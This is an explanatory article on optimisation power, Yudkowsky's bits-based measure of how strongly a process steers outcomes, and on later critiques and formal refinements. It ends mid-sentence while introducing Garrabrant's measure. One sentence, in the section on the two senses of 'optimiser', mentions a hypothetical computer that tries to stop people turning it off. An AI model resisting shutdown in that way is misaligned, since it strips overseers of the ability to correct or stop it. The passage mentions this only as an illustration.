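# Optimisation power: comparing intelligences across substrates, and whether biological limits bind them

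## What comparing optimisers involves

Optimisation power is a measure of how strongly a process steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed it in a 2008 series of blog posts about what intelligence is. It belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to define goals, decisions and agency mathematically. Roughly, the measure is how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been without any steering. The definition doesn't depend on what does the steering, so a brain, a computer program and a population of beetles could in principle all receive a score.

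Comparing things that get results but have little else in common requires a measure of optimisation power. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the examples of natural selection, which produced the rabbit, human engineers, who produced the Toyota Corolla, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which produced winning positions against Garry Kasparov. Chance would practically never produce any of these results. A Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and a process that tried one random arrangement of them per Planck interval (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds) would run for many ages of the universe before it produced anything with wheels. Shaking a box of molecules does not produce rabbits either, which creationists cite against evolution. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection is a different process, because it keeps the chance changes that work and builds on them.

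An IQ test cannot rank the three, because it compares people with other people on tasks that people find moderately hard. Natural selection cannot take one, and Deep Blue, which only plays chess, would fail it. A test that suits the machine would not solve the problem either. Bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators are better at arithmetic, as Nick Bostrom observed in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes, but nobody concludes that a calculator is more intelligent than a person.

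### The ingredients of a score

A panel of ten switches, each either up or down, can illustrate the basic terms. The *outcome space* is the set of outcomes considered possible when someone computes a score, here the panel's 1,024 settings. A *preference ordering* ranks those outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. In this example, settings with more switches up rank higher. The *baseline distribution* gives the probability each outcome would have had if the optimiser had not acted. If the switches would otherwise move at random, each setting has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The optimiser here is a person who leaves all ten switches up.

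The measure uses a logarithm to turn that 1 in 1,024 into a score. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times one has to double 1 to reach it. Ten doublings make 1,024, so the person with the switches scores ten *bits*. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million. Logarithms are a convenience, needed because the raw odds quickly become unreadable. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that it would take far more than a trillion random reshufflings of a book's letters to match Shakespeare. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as preferred as the one achieved.

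A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, so unlike a preference ordering, it expresses how much better one outcome is than another. Valuing ten switches up at 100 and nine at 99 gives the same ordering as valuing ten at 100 and nine at 1, but the stakes are very different. The units are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature unchanged. Comparing the utilities of two optimisers with different utility functions therefore can't show which did better. Bits avoid this problem because they measure probability, which has the same units for every optimiser.

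The baseline can be defined in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Yudkowsky describes it both as a random selection from the outcome space and as what would happen "in the absence of optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which can represent what one expects if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) uses a reference agent, for instance one that leaves the environment to run its course. If the switches flap at random, these definitions agree. If springs push the switches up, the definitions disagree, because a random setting has all ten up once in 1,024 times, while a panel left alone has all ten up every time. A person who walks in and leaves them up is therefore credited with ten bits against the random baseline and none against the baseline of leaving the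 panel alone.

*Substrate* means the physical material and mechanism in which an optimiser runs, such as neurons, transistors or a breeding population. The calculation in the panel example is the same whether a child or a motor moves the switches, which is why the measure appeals to anyone who wants to compare minds, machines and evolution.

### Where the idea came from

Before Yudkowsky wrote, Legg and Hutter had gathered some 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007): 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Many of the psychologists' definitions list faculties such as memory, judgement and abstraction, while Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter used the recurring features to write their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's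 ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also formalised it as *universal intelligence*, which sums expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, dismissed dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions of intelligence as "mere black boxes containing human parts". Several AI researchers' definitions came close to what he wanted. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, for example, had defined intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. But he also wanted a measure in bits, which none of the definitions provided.

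*My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Yudkowsky came to this idea. He had spent years thinking about human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites because intelligence looks ahead while selection plays everything out in reality. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that neither thinks nor evolves, a physical effect that simply constrains what can happen. He now had to ask what all three cases share, and he concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

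He preferred this to "achieving goals" because a goal is already a mental notion. Once people talk of goals, they start to wonder whether the goals are wise, or whether the system might come to see that its makers meant something else. Those questions don't apply to the device in the story. One reader replied that they had always thought about AI in terms of equations and didn't see why this was important. The reader is probably right about a chess program, since "achieves its goal" and "squeezes the board into won positions" mean much the same thing there. The change of wording matters more for natural selection, which can't state its aims.

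### What a good definition should do

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also lists Yudkowsky's standards for a definition of intelligence, and he explains the first three through flight. A definition should separate form from function. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, does not do this. It is like saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but does not help someone build an aeroplane. A definition should also be quantitative, as a theory of lift is, so that an engineer can work out how far a design is from flying.

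IQ is already a number, but it is too specific to humans to compare intelligences in general. Yudkowsky likens it to a "Fly-Q" test for the Wright brothers, standardised on the average pigeon and full of items about wingspan and manoeuvres in the air, which would have taught them mainly about pigeons. He wanted a definition that avoids this parochialism, lets an observer recognise intelligence without knowing in advance what the system wants, and can compare systems that want different things. It should also get the extreme cases right. Something that can enclose a star in solar collectors should score high, and something that could not build a wooden wagon, even with hands and the wish to do so, should not.

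By another of his standards, a definition of intelligence is too narrow if it excludes creative shortcuts. Chess skill is a poor general measure because in real life a player can also break the rules, by removing the opponent's queen from the board or shooting the opponent.

Meeting this demand means giving up precision. A chess rating is precise because the rules exclude everything except legal moves. Once the stolen queens and the shootings are included, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them baseline probabilities. Yudkowsky saw this conflict and gave up on exact measurement, saying that nobody can compute optimisation power for a real-world problem. He compares it with ideal Bayesian reasoning, which is also unattainable but still defines what people's approximations are approximating. This defence is only as good as the approximations. He also drew up these standards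 to explain a definition he had already proposed, so the fact that it meets most of them is weak evidence in its favour.

### Optimisers and agents

The word "optimiser" has no agreed meaning. Here it means any process, with or without a mind, that moves the world towards outcomes that rank higher in some ordering. An *agent* is an optimiser that chooses actions based on their expected consequences, as a builder does. The difficult cases are processes that move the world towards higher-ranked outcomes but don't appear to expect anything.

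Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system broadly, as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It takes a guess, computes which direction reduces the error, moves the guess a small step that way and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer. The definition also includes trees and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Agents with goals are a subset of optimising systems.

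Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a much narrower definition. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through a range of options and scores them against an objective that it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't qualify, because its designer did the searching. Flint's tree is also excluded, since on their account plants mostly run heuristics that evolution selected beforehand.

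The wide sense suits a measure that looks only at outcomes, but it needs a restriction. If any ordering of outcomes is allowed, a bottle cap is a perfect optimiser of behaving like a bottle cap. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a practical test: calling something an optimiser should make its behaviour easier to predict than a plainer description would. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because saying that it wants heads makes its behaviour no easier to predict than saying that it always lands heads.

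By the definition above, natural selection is an optimiser but not an agent. *Thou Art Godshatter* grants that it "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only by depending on the actual consequences. A variant spreads after it has helped its carriers, and nothing in the process represents that help beforehand. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* disagreed, at least about human origins, because intelligent creatures with eyes and foresight made the choices that shaped us. That seems a good reason to say that evolution contains agents, but a weaker one for calling the whole process an agent. Natural selection is sometimes not even an optimiser, because allele A can displace B, B displace C, and C displace A again, which leaves no consistent ranking for the population to move up.

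Gradient descent, which tunes the internal numbers of most present-day AI models, is closer to a borderline case. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a straightforward algorithm rather than an intelligent agent choosing what to create. But the slope it computes is a sort of forecast, because it gives the effect of a very small step before the algorithm takes it. Someone could insist on calling it an agent, provided they admitted that it forecasts nothing beyond that step.

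Part of this dispute comes from a confusion between two meanings of "optimiser", which Skalse (2019) tried to clear up in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. A system may solve an optimisation problem, as a program for linear equations under constraints does, or it may push its surroundings in a certain direction, as people do. Having one ability does not imply having the other. One critic replied that every computation is a physical event, so the equation-solver already acts on the world. Skalse had anticipated a version of this objection at the end of the post, comparing a computer that solves such problems very fast with one that solves them and also tries to stop people turning it off. The critic is right that the boundary is not sharp, but it is hard to deny that the two computers differ.

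A score in bits can be calculated without considering any of this, but the conclusions people draw from the score depend on it. In Flint's valley, the ball reaches the bottom with or without a robot whose goal is to get it there, so both systems score the same number of bits against the same baseline. If a barrier is put across the valley, the ball on its own stops there, while the robot lifts it over.

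### Rival uses of the word "power"

From here on, "power" means the total score in bits, as it did for Yudkowsky. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page from a research group in agent foundations, instead defines optimisation power as optimisation per unit time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit time. If two processes each reach a twenty-bit outcome, one in an hour and the other in a million years, they have equal power in Yudkowsky's sense, but in Dovetail's sense the faster one has nearly nine billion times as much. Dovetail's definition fits the physical analogy better, but most of the literature follows the older usage. Dovetail describes the terminology as unsettled, and its *Defining optimization* adds that there is not yet an accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

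The amount of search a process uses to reach its result is another quantity. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed reserving "power" for the visible effect on the world and "effort", or "pressure", for the amount of search behind it. An exhaustive search and an inspired guess that reach the same answer have equal power but involve very different amounts of effort.

The score also differs from the everyday meaning of intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected under the same post that wealth and political power also let people bring about unlikely things. He is right, and the score does not distinguish results achieved through clever planning from results achieved through money. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimisation in an arbitrary domain. He reserved the word for optimisation that is both efficient and able to cross from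 one domain to another.

### A common scale and a human ceiling

Two claims depend on the measure. The first is that optimisers on different substrates can be compared on a single scale, and the second is that human biology does not set the upper limit of that scale. People discussing superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest) tend to conflate them.

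A common scale for optimisers would not show that anything ranks above humans. Brains might lie close to a limit that binds every optimiser, in which case the scale would be valid but little could rank far above humans. Conversely, someone could show that machines escape a particular constraint on brains, such as the size of the skull, without having a single measure that covers both.

There may also be no single scale on which all optimisers can be ranked. When Hanson pressed him on how to allow for resources, Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be compared. Such a ranking need not have a single highest member. Anyone who says that machines can exceed human limits would then have to specify at which tasks and with what resources.

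## Scoring an outcome by how rare it is

Yudkowsky's definition gives this formula for an outcome *x*:

optimisation power of *x* = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

where P is the baseline distribution. To find the probability, someone ranks the outcomes and adds up the baseline probabilities of *x* and every other outcome at least as good.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an optimiser that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and their total probability is a quarter, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 bits because every outcome is at least as good.

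A one-in-a-million target scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Optimization* describes such a target as a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match it. This description is loose, because a million tries, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would find a match only about 63% of the time.

Each extra bit halves the probability that remains. Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, puts this in percentiles in *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023): an outcome at the 50th percentile of the baseline scores one bit, and an outcome at the 75th scores two. The scores therefore rise slowly at first and steeply near the top, as they do for the panel of ten randomly set switches, where more switches up is better:

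| Switches up | Settings at least as good (of 1,024) | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 176 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

The sum has to include the better outcomes as well as the one achieved. Each setting of the panel has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a setting with five specified switches up is as improbable as the one with all ten up. If the score used only that probability, every setting would earn ten bits. Because the sum includes every outcome at least as good, an outcome has to be both improbable and high in the ranking to score well.

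It also lets the measure handle outcomes that vary continuously. If someone draws a number between 0 and 1 at random, the chance of getting exactly 0.75 is zero, but the chance of getting 0.75 or more is a quarter. If higher numbers are better, 0.75 scores two bits. Only the best point gets an infinite score, and Altair accepts this because hitting it by chance would be infinitely surprising.

Because the scale starts at the worst outcome, a randomly chosen outcome scores above zero on average. It is as likely as not to beat the median, so Altair puts the "default" at about one bit. With eight equally likely outcomes, the average is 1.1 bits. He says he is somewhat uncomfortable with this, and suspects that the difference between two scores will be more useful than either score, as with voltages. Moving from the fourth best of the eight outcomes to the best adds 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and moving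 back gives a change of −2.

### From outcomes to actions

Luck can produce a high score. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* brought up fair roulette, which intelligence cannot influence. A gambler who wins a bet on one number on a 37-pocket wheel has reached a 1-in-37 outcome, which scores 5.2 bits, but deserves no credit for it.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with this by scoring actions as well as outcomes. An action's score is its expected score, which is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the action leads to each. The roulette bet has a 1-in-37 chance of scoring 5.2 bits and otherwise scores zero, so its expected score is 0.14 bits. A bet on any other single number has the same expected score, as it should, because no number is a better choice than another.

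But taking an expectation requires an assumption that a ranking doesn't justify. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* compares two agents. The first is equally likely to reach the best or third-best outcome. The second reaches the second-best outcome 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. A ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

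Expected bits give an answer, but it can be the wrong one. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent scores 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If the four best outcomes save 100, 99, 10 and 9 lives, though, the first agent saves 55 lives on average and the second saves 98. Averaging bits goes wrong here because it treats rarity as if it were what the agent wanted. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* argues similarly that using the scores this way turns the ranking into a reward to maximise, and so doubts whether rankings are much use when outcomes depend on chance.

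Yudkowsky recognised that uncertain plans require more than a ranking. In *Optimization* he proposes using a utility function for them and measuring what fraction of all possible plans would have equal or greater expected utility. This measures the rarity of plans rather than outcomes, and it depends on the observer's forecasts. If the optimiser predicts the consequences of its plans better than the observer does, the observer will underrate it. The main sign of this would be that the optimiser's plans keep turning out better, on average, than the observer expected.

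### Adding scores together

Bits add across independent systems because independent probabilities multiply. If an optimiser hits a one-in-four target in one system and a one-in-eight target in another, the probability of hitting both by chance is one in 32. The optimiser scores 2 bits for the first target, 3 bits for the second, and 5 bits for the two together.

Adding the scores of separate parts gives the exact joint score only if "at least as good" means at least as good in every part. A panel with nine of its ten switches up scores nine bits if we treat it as ten separate systems, each with its own preferred position, because each switch that is up scores one bit. It scores only 6.5 bits if we treat it as a single system, because the ranking ignores which switch is down, so ten different settings count as equally good. When success in one part can make up for failure in another, a random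 outcome is more likely to do equally well, and the joint score can be lower.

Additivity also has the odd consequence that a program can raise its score by repeating the same feat. Suppose random moves would beat a certain chess opponent once in 1,024 games. A program scores 10 bits for beating this opponent once and 1,000 bits for beating it a hundred times, without any change to its code.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar issue when he distinguishes optimisation power from impressiveness. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the program once, but it has to find good moves afresh in each game. People who know that a simple program can produce many solutions tend to be no more impressed by all the solutions together than by the writing of the program. He concludes that impressiveness is the more complicated notion, because it depends on how humans approach a problem.

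The growing total is a sensible record of how much of the world a process has steered, since winning a hundred games steers more of it than winning one, but it is not a sensible rating of a chess player. Anyone comparing two players would have to give them the same number of games or divide each total by the number played. Defining power as a rate over time, as Dovetail does, also stops the figure from growing with every game, but a program that plays faster then counts as more powerful.

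### The switch and the photon

The measure is closely related to entropy, which here means the number of bits needed to specify a system's detailed state, given what someone already knows about it. If eight states are equally likely, that takes 3 bits. If the person learns that the system is in one of the two best states, it takes only 1 more bit. The difference is 2 bits, which is also the score for reaching the second-best outcome. Altair therefore describes the score as the *negentropy*, or shortfall of entropy, of the set of states at least as good as the one achieved.

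Optimisation is possible even though the second law of thermodynamics prevents the total entropy of an isolated system from falling. Yudkowsky explains how with the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set, so it has one bit of entropy. Someone then forces it into the "saved" position. Only one position is now possible, so the switch's entropy is zero.

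At the microscopic level, the laws of physics don't let two different starting states of the whole system evolve into the same final state, so some trace of the switch's old position must survive outside the switch. In the example, a photon of waste heat carries the lost bit into space. Physical entropy has not fallen, but people care about the switch and not the photon, so the entropy of the things they care about is one bit lower.

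Yudkowsky thinks this is "pretty much what life is all about". It works only because preferences depend on some features of the world and not others. Someone with maximally disordered preferences would care about the exact state of every stray photon as much as about the switch, and so would have nowhere harmless to dump the entropy. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would then rule out optimisation altogether.

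Optimisers do not always create order in the ordinary sense. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame* considers a container with one kind of gas in each half, and an ordering that ranks higher-entropy states as better. The gases mix without any help, so the container moves up the ordering while its physical entropy increases. If every arrangement of the molecules is equally likely in the baseline, the container still scores only about as high as a random arrangement would, because a random arrangement would be about as well mixed.

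### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky also interprets the score in Bayesian terms, as a measure of how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed that no optimiser was at work. On this reading, a 20-bit result is strong reason to suspect an optimiser, because chance so rarely produces such a result.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that scoring an outcome by its rarity repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. It therefore includes results that did not occur and leaves out how well the rival hypothesis predicted the result that did. The commenter wanted to compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without optimisation. Suppose everyone knows that any optimiser in the area would deliver at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against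 an optimiser, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's reading works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. If the range runs from 0 to 100 bits and outcomes are finely graded, such an optimiser scores between 10 and 11 bits once in 100 tries. Chance does so once in 2,048, so the score favours an optimiser by about 20 to 1. A score between 3 and 4 bits favours chance by about 6 to 1, because chance produces it once in 16 tries and the optimiser still only once in 100. Someone looking at that score alone might take it as a mild sign of steering, because chance reaches 3 bits or more only one time in eight.

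The objection seems correct that people can't use the score to estimate how likely it is that an optimiser was present unless they also know what optimisers tend to achieve. The objection is weaker when the score is used only to describe a result. For example, someone who already knows that a program is playing chess doesn't need the score to detect the program.

The Bayesian reading came up again in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. One reader found it strange that an agent's results become less surprising the more someone knows about its inner workings, as if an optimisation algorithm stopped being one once its writer knew where it would end up. Another replied that the score measures how surprised a person would be if they believed there was no optimiser, so knowing all about the real one doesn't change it.

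This answers the complaint about the number, but the first reader was also uneasy that the number rests on probabilities, which describe an observer's uncertainty, while optimisation looks like a fact about the world. A third participant pointed out that thermodynamics has the same difficulty. If entropy reflects what people don't know, it seems to follow that ice cubes melt because people become less certain about them, which can't be right. So the difficulty isn't unique to optimisation, though the choice of baseline remains a separate problem.

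### Rarity and difficulty

An outcome can get a high score even if it is easy to bring about. The third participant also gave an example of this, in which two buttons sit next to each other. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, gave another example. One task is to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total. Another is to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each, and a correct answer to either then scores the same number of bits. But the first only takes subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves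 every case of the second efficiently. The commenter saw little use in a definition under which a basic calculator program scores as high as a machine that could solve all such formulas.

Yudkowsky had already replied to a similar worry under his own post. A reader had asked about two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and the other with many. An optimiser can find the top of the single hill by always going up, but the highest of many hills is much harder to find because going up may lead to the wrong summit. Yet a random choice has the same chance of hitting the highest point in either landscape.

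He answered that difficulty depends on who is searching, so a problem that stumps one mind may be trivial for another. Human engineers and natural selection, which works on strands of DNA, search different landscapes even when they face the same problem. Chess might look pointless to a sufficiently advanced mind because a simple program can solve it. Programmers had by then written a program that played provably correct draughts. He argued that if a known, mechanical solution meant that a task took no optimisation, playing draughts would take none.

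That is a good reason to leave difficulty out of a score meant to cover brains, programs and breeding populations, since different things are difficult for each. But the score doesn't show what else an optimiser could do. A calculator that scores 30 bits at subtraction may score zero on a logical puzzle where success is just as rare. The score also leaves out the time and computation spent on the search, which is a separate objection with its own literature.

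### Rarity and value

Armstrong complained that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He wrote that an AI "is not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only very slightly better.

One of his commenters gave an example in which every solution to a problem has a value between 0 and 1, such as a probability of success, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. Reaching that half takes one bit. With another 100 bits, an optimiser would find a solution that random guessing would match about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ tries, but the improvement could be no more than 0.01.

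The same commenter used the example to defend the measure, arguing that the statement of a problem already determines how much a solution at each percentile is worth, even if nobody can work this out without solving the problem. If the extra 100 bits add almost no value, that is because good solutions are common, and no optimiser could gain more from those bits. Another reader even saw it as an advantage that the score reflects how little room there is for improvement in that direction.

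The defence is convincing when two optimisers work on the same problem with the same ranking and baseline. The one with more bits has reached a better outcome, and the measure isn't flawed just because that outcome may be only slightly better. But Armstrong was asking which AI systems to fear, and for that purpose the value each bit adds on a given problem matters as much as the number of bits the optimiser has. On a different problem, where each further bit doubled the value of the solution, ten more bits would multiply it by 1,024. An optimiser with 101 bits on the flat problem may therefore matter much less than one with 20 bits on the steep one.

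The score also doesn't measure how good the missed outcomes were or how bad the avoided ones were. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair compares two optimisers that reach outcomes of equal utility, with the same baseline probability of doing at least as well, so both get the same number of bits. If some of the outcomes above the one achieved are enormously better in the second case, the second optimiser looks less impressive because it has passed up much more. If instead some of the outcomes below are terrible in the second case, it looks more impressive because it has avoided them.

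Part of the disagreement is about whether a measure of optimisation should include value. One reader of Armstrong's post thought that the quality of a solution depended on the utility function, not on the optimisation process. Another gave the example of two investors, one maximising dollars and the other the logarithm of dollars. They rank all definite sums in the same order, so they would give the same result the same score. But they can disagree about gambles. If each had $100,000 and could exchange it for an even chance of $10,000 or $250,000, the first would accept, because the average is $130,000. The second would refuse, because the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of only $50,000.

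## Scoring the size of an improvement

The two investors disagree because they value an extra dollar differently, and a ranking of outcomes can't express that difference. Averaging bits leaves it out too, which is why the agent that saved fewer lives scored higher. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel gave a simpler example later in 2023, in a follow-up to their *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a baseline probability of one third. One action always leads to the middle outcome. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. A second action is equally likely to lead to the worst outcome, which scores 0 bits, or the best, which scores 1.58. It averages 0.79 bits, so it beats the first action even though its expected utility is 2 and the first action's is 3.

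The measure does even worse when the options are compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 2.33, which is higher than the gamble's, and averages 0.72 bits. The sure 3 is the only option that improves on this baseline, but it gets the lowest score in bits of the three.

The obvious remedy is to include the size of the improvement in the score, without letting the score depend on the utility function's unit or zero point, which are arbitrary. The score should therefore use only ratios of differences in utility, such as the fact that the step from 0 to 3 is three times as large as the step from 3 to 4.

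### Putting utilities into the score

In an early attempt in 2012, Altair tentatively defined optimisation power as the rate at which expected utility rises, divided by the size of its current level. For a single action, this becomes the rise in expected utility divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility. The division cancels the unit, but the score still depends on where zero is set. An action that raises expected utility from 10 to 12 scores 0.2. Adding 90 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, but the rise is then from 100 to 102 and the score is 0.02. Subtracting 10 instead makes the baseline zero, so the score is undefined.

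A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing the rise by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how widely the utilities vary. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the zero point, so this solves the problem. In the three-outcome example it is 1.7, so the sure 3 scores 0.39 and the gamble scores −0.20. The order is now correct, but the scores are no longer in bits.

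*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to score the size of an improvement in bits. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best one supplies four sevenths of the total, so it scores 0.81 bits.

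A single irrelevant outcome can ruin this version. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of minus one million and zero probability raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 bits. Relative to that minimum, the other three utilities are practically equal, so the formula gives nearly the same score as the rank-based one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that a terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but this formula doesn't allow that.

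The share formula also fails in the case that motivated it. The second best of three outcomes was supposed to score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. It scores zero in both cases, because the worst outcome contributes none of the utility and the other two therefore always contribute all of it.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, connected utility to bits in another way in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes assigned higher probability, ideally using −log₂ *q* bits for an outcome assigned probability *q*. Wentworth assigns higher probability to outcomes with higher utility, so optimising the world means shortening its description in that code.

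In a base-2 version, each outcome gets a probability in proportion to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25. The ideal descriptions are then 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. The sure 3 takes 1.64 bits to describe, and an even gamble between 0 and 4 takes 2.64 on average. This one-bit difference matches the one-unit difference in expected utility, because each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit.

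This average length is the sum of the outcome's entropy, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average of log₂(*P*/*Q*) when outcomes follow *P*. It gives the average number of extra bits needed to encode those outcomes with a code designed for *Q* instead of *P*. The KL divergence is 1.64 bits for both the sure 3 and the gamble, so the gamble does worse only because its entropy is one bit higher.

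The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a scale for optimisation power. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 preserves the preferences but makes the sure option beat the gamble by two bits instead of one. The bits are relabelled units of utility, so they are equally arbitrary.

### Six requirements and what they allow

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. Their model was Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned the vague notion of information into a quantity in bits. They imposed six formal requirements:

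1. Continuity: a small change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a small change in the score.
2. Free choice of unit: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Free choice of zero: adding the same constant to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. No credit for no change: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
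5. Agreement with expected utility: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Averaging: if someone picks between two actions at random, the score of this mixture is the weighted average of the two actions' scores.

The averaging requirement makes it possible to score single outcomes. In Shannon's theory, each message carries a certain amount of information, and entropy is the average amount over messages. Likewise, a measure that meets the requirement gives each outcome a score, and an action's score is the average over its outcomes.

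Each of the earlier measures breaks at least one requirement:

| Measure | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Average rank-based score | Continuity, no credit for no change, agreement with expected utility |
| Share of extra utility | Continuity, no credit for no change, agreement with expected utility |
| Altair's proportional rise | Free choice of zero |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | Free choice of unit |

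The rank-based score is not continuous because it changes abruptly when two outcomes tie. In the example, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits as the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 to 2.99. When that utility reaches 3, every outcome is at least as good as the middle one, so the middle outcome's score drops to zero.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then proved that a measure that meets all six requirements can only be a rescaled expected utility:

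score = *c* × (expected utility after the action − expected utility of the baseline)

The multiplier *c* is positive. It can depend on the baseline and the preferences, but not on the action.

The proof starts from the averaging requirement. Any uncertain result is a mixture of certain ones, so an action's score has to be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. For a given baseline and set of preferences, these outcome scores therefore work as a utility function. Because the measure has to agree with expected utility, this new function ranks all gambles in the same order as the original one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The new function is therefore the original multiplied by some positive *c*, plus a constant. Doing nothing has to score zero, which fixes the constant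 and gives the formula. Since the unit is arbitrary, *c* has to halve whenever someone doubles the utilities.

Continuity needs an exception for an optimiser that is indifferent between all outcomes. Scaling all the utilities down towards zero doesn't change the score, because the unit of utility doesn't matter. But once the utilities reach zero, no action changes expected utility, so every action has to score zero and the score jumps.

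Measures that meet the six requirements do exist (with that exception), although people sometimes call the theorem an impossibility result. One is the rise in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted a measure that would reveal things that are hard to see by thinking about utility directly, as information does for probability. A rescaled expected utility seems unlikely to do that. They took the theorem as moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure within the six requirements, and left open whether a cleverly chosen multiplier might do better.

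The theorem also doesn't show that the requirements are right. One reader asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimisation power than getting a menial job, just because the job pays more. If power means the ability to bring about difficult things, its score needn't follow expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found this reasonable, but replied that people may only want to credit useful optimisation. In their view, someone who robs banks without enjoying it or making much money isn't very impressive, however hard the robberies are.

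The requirements also don't cover optimisation in several steps. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and a similar rule for successive acts of optimisation might narrow the choice of multiplier. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered this the most promising direction but didn't pursue it.

### Crediting the least disturbance

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the averaging requirement. It starts with a notion of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The action's score is the least disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence for the disturbance, though other measures would also fit the idea:

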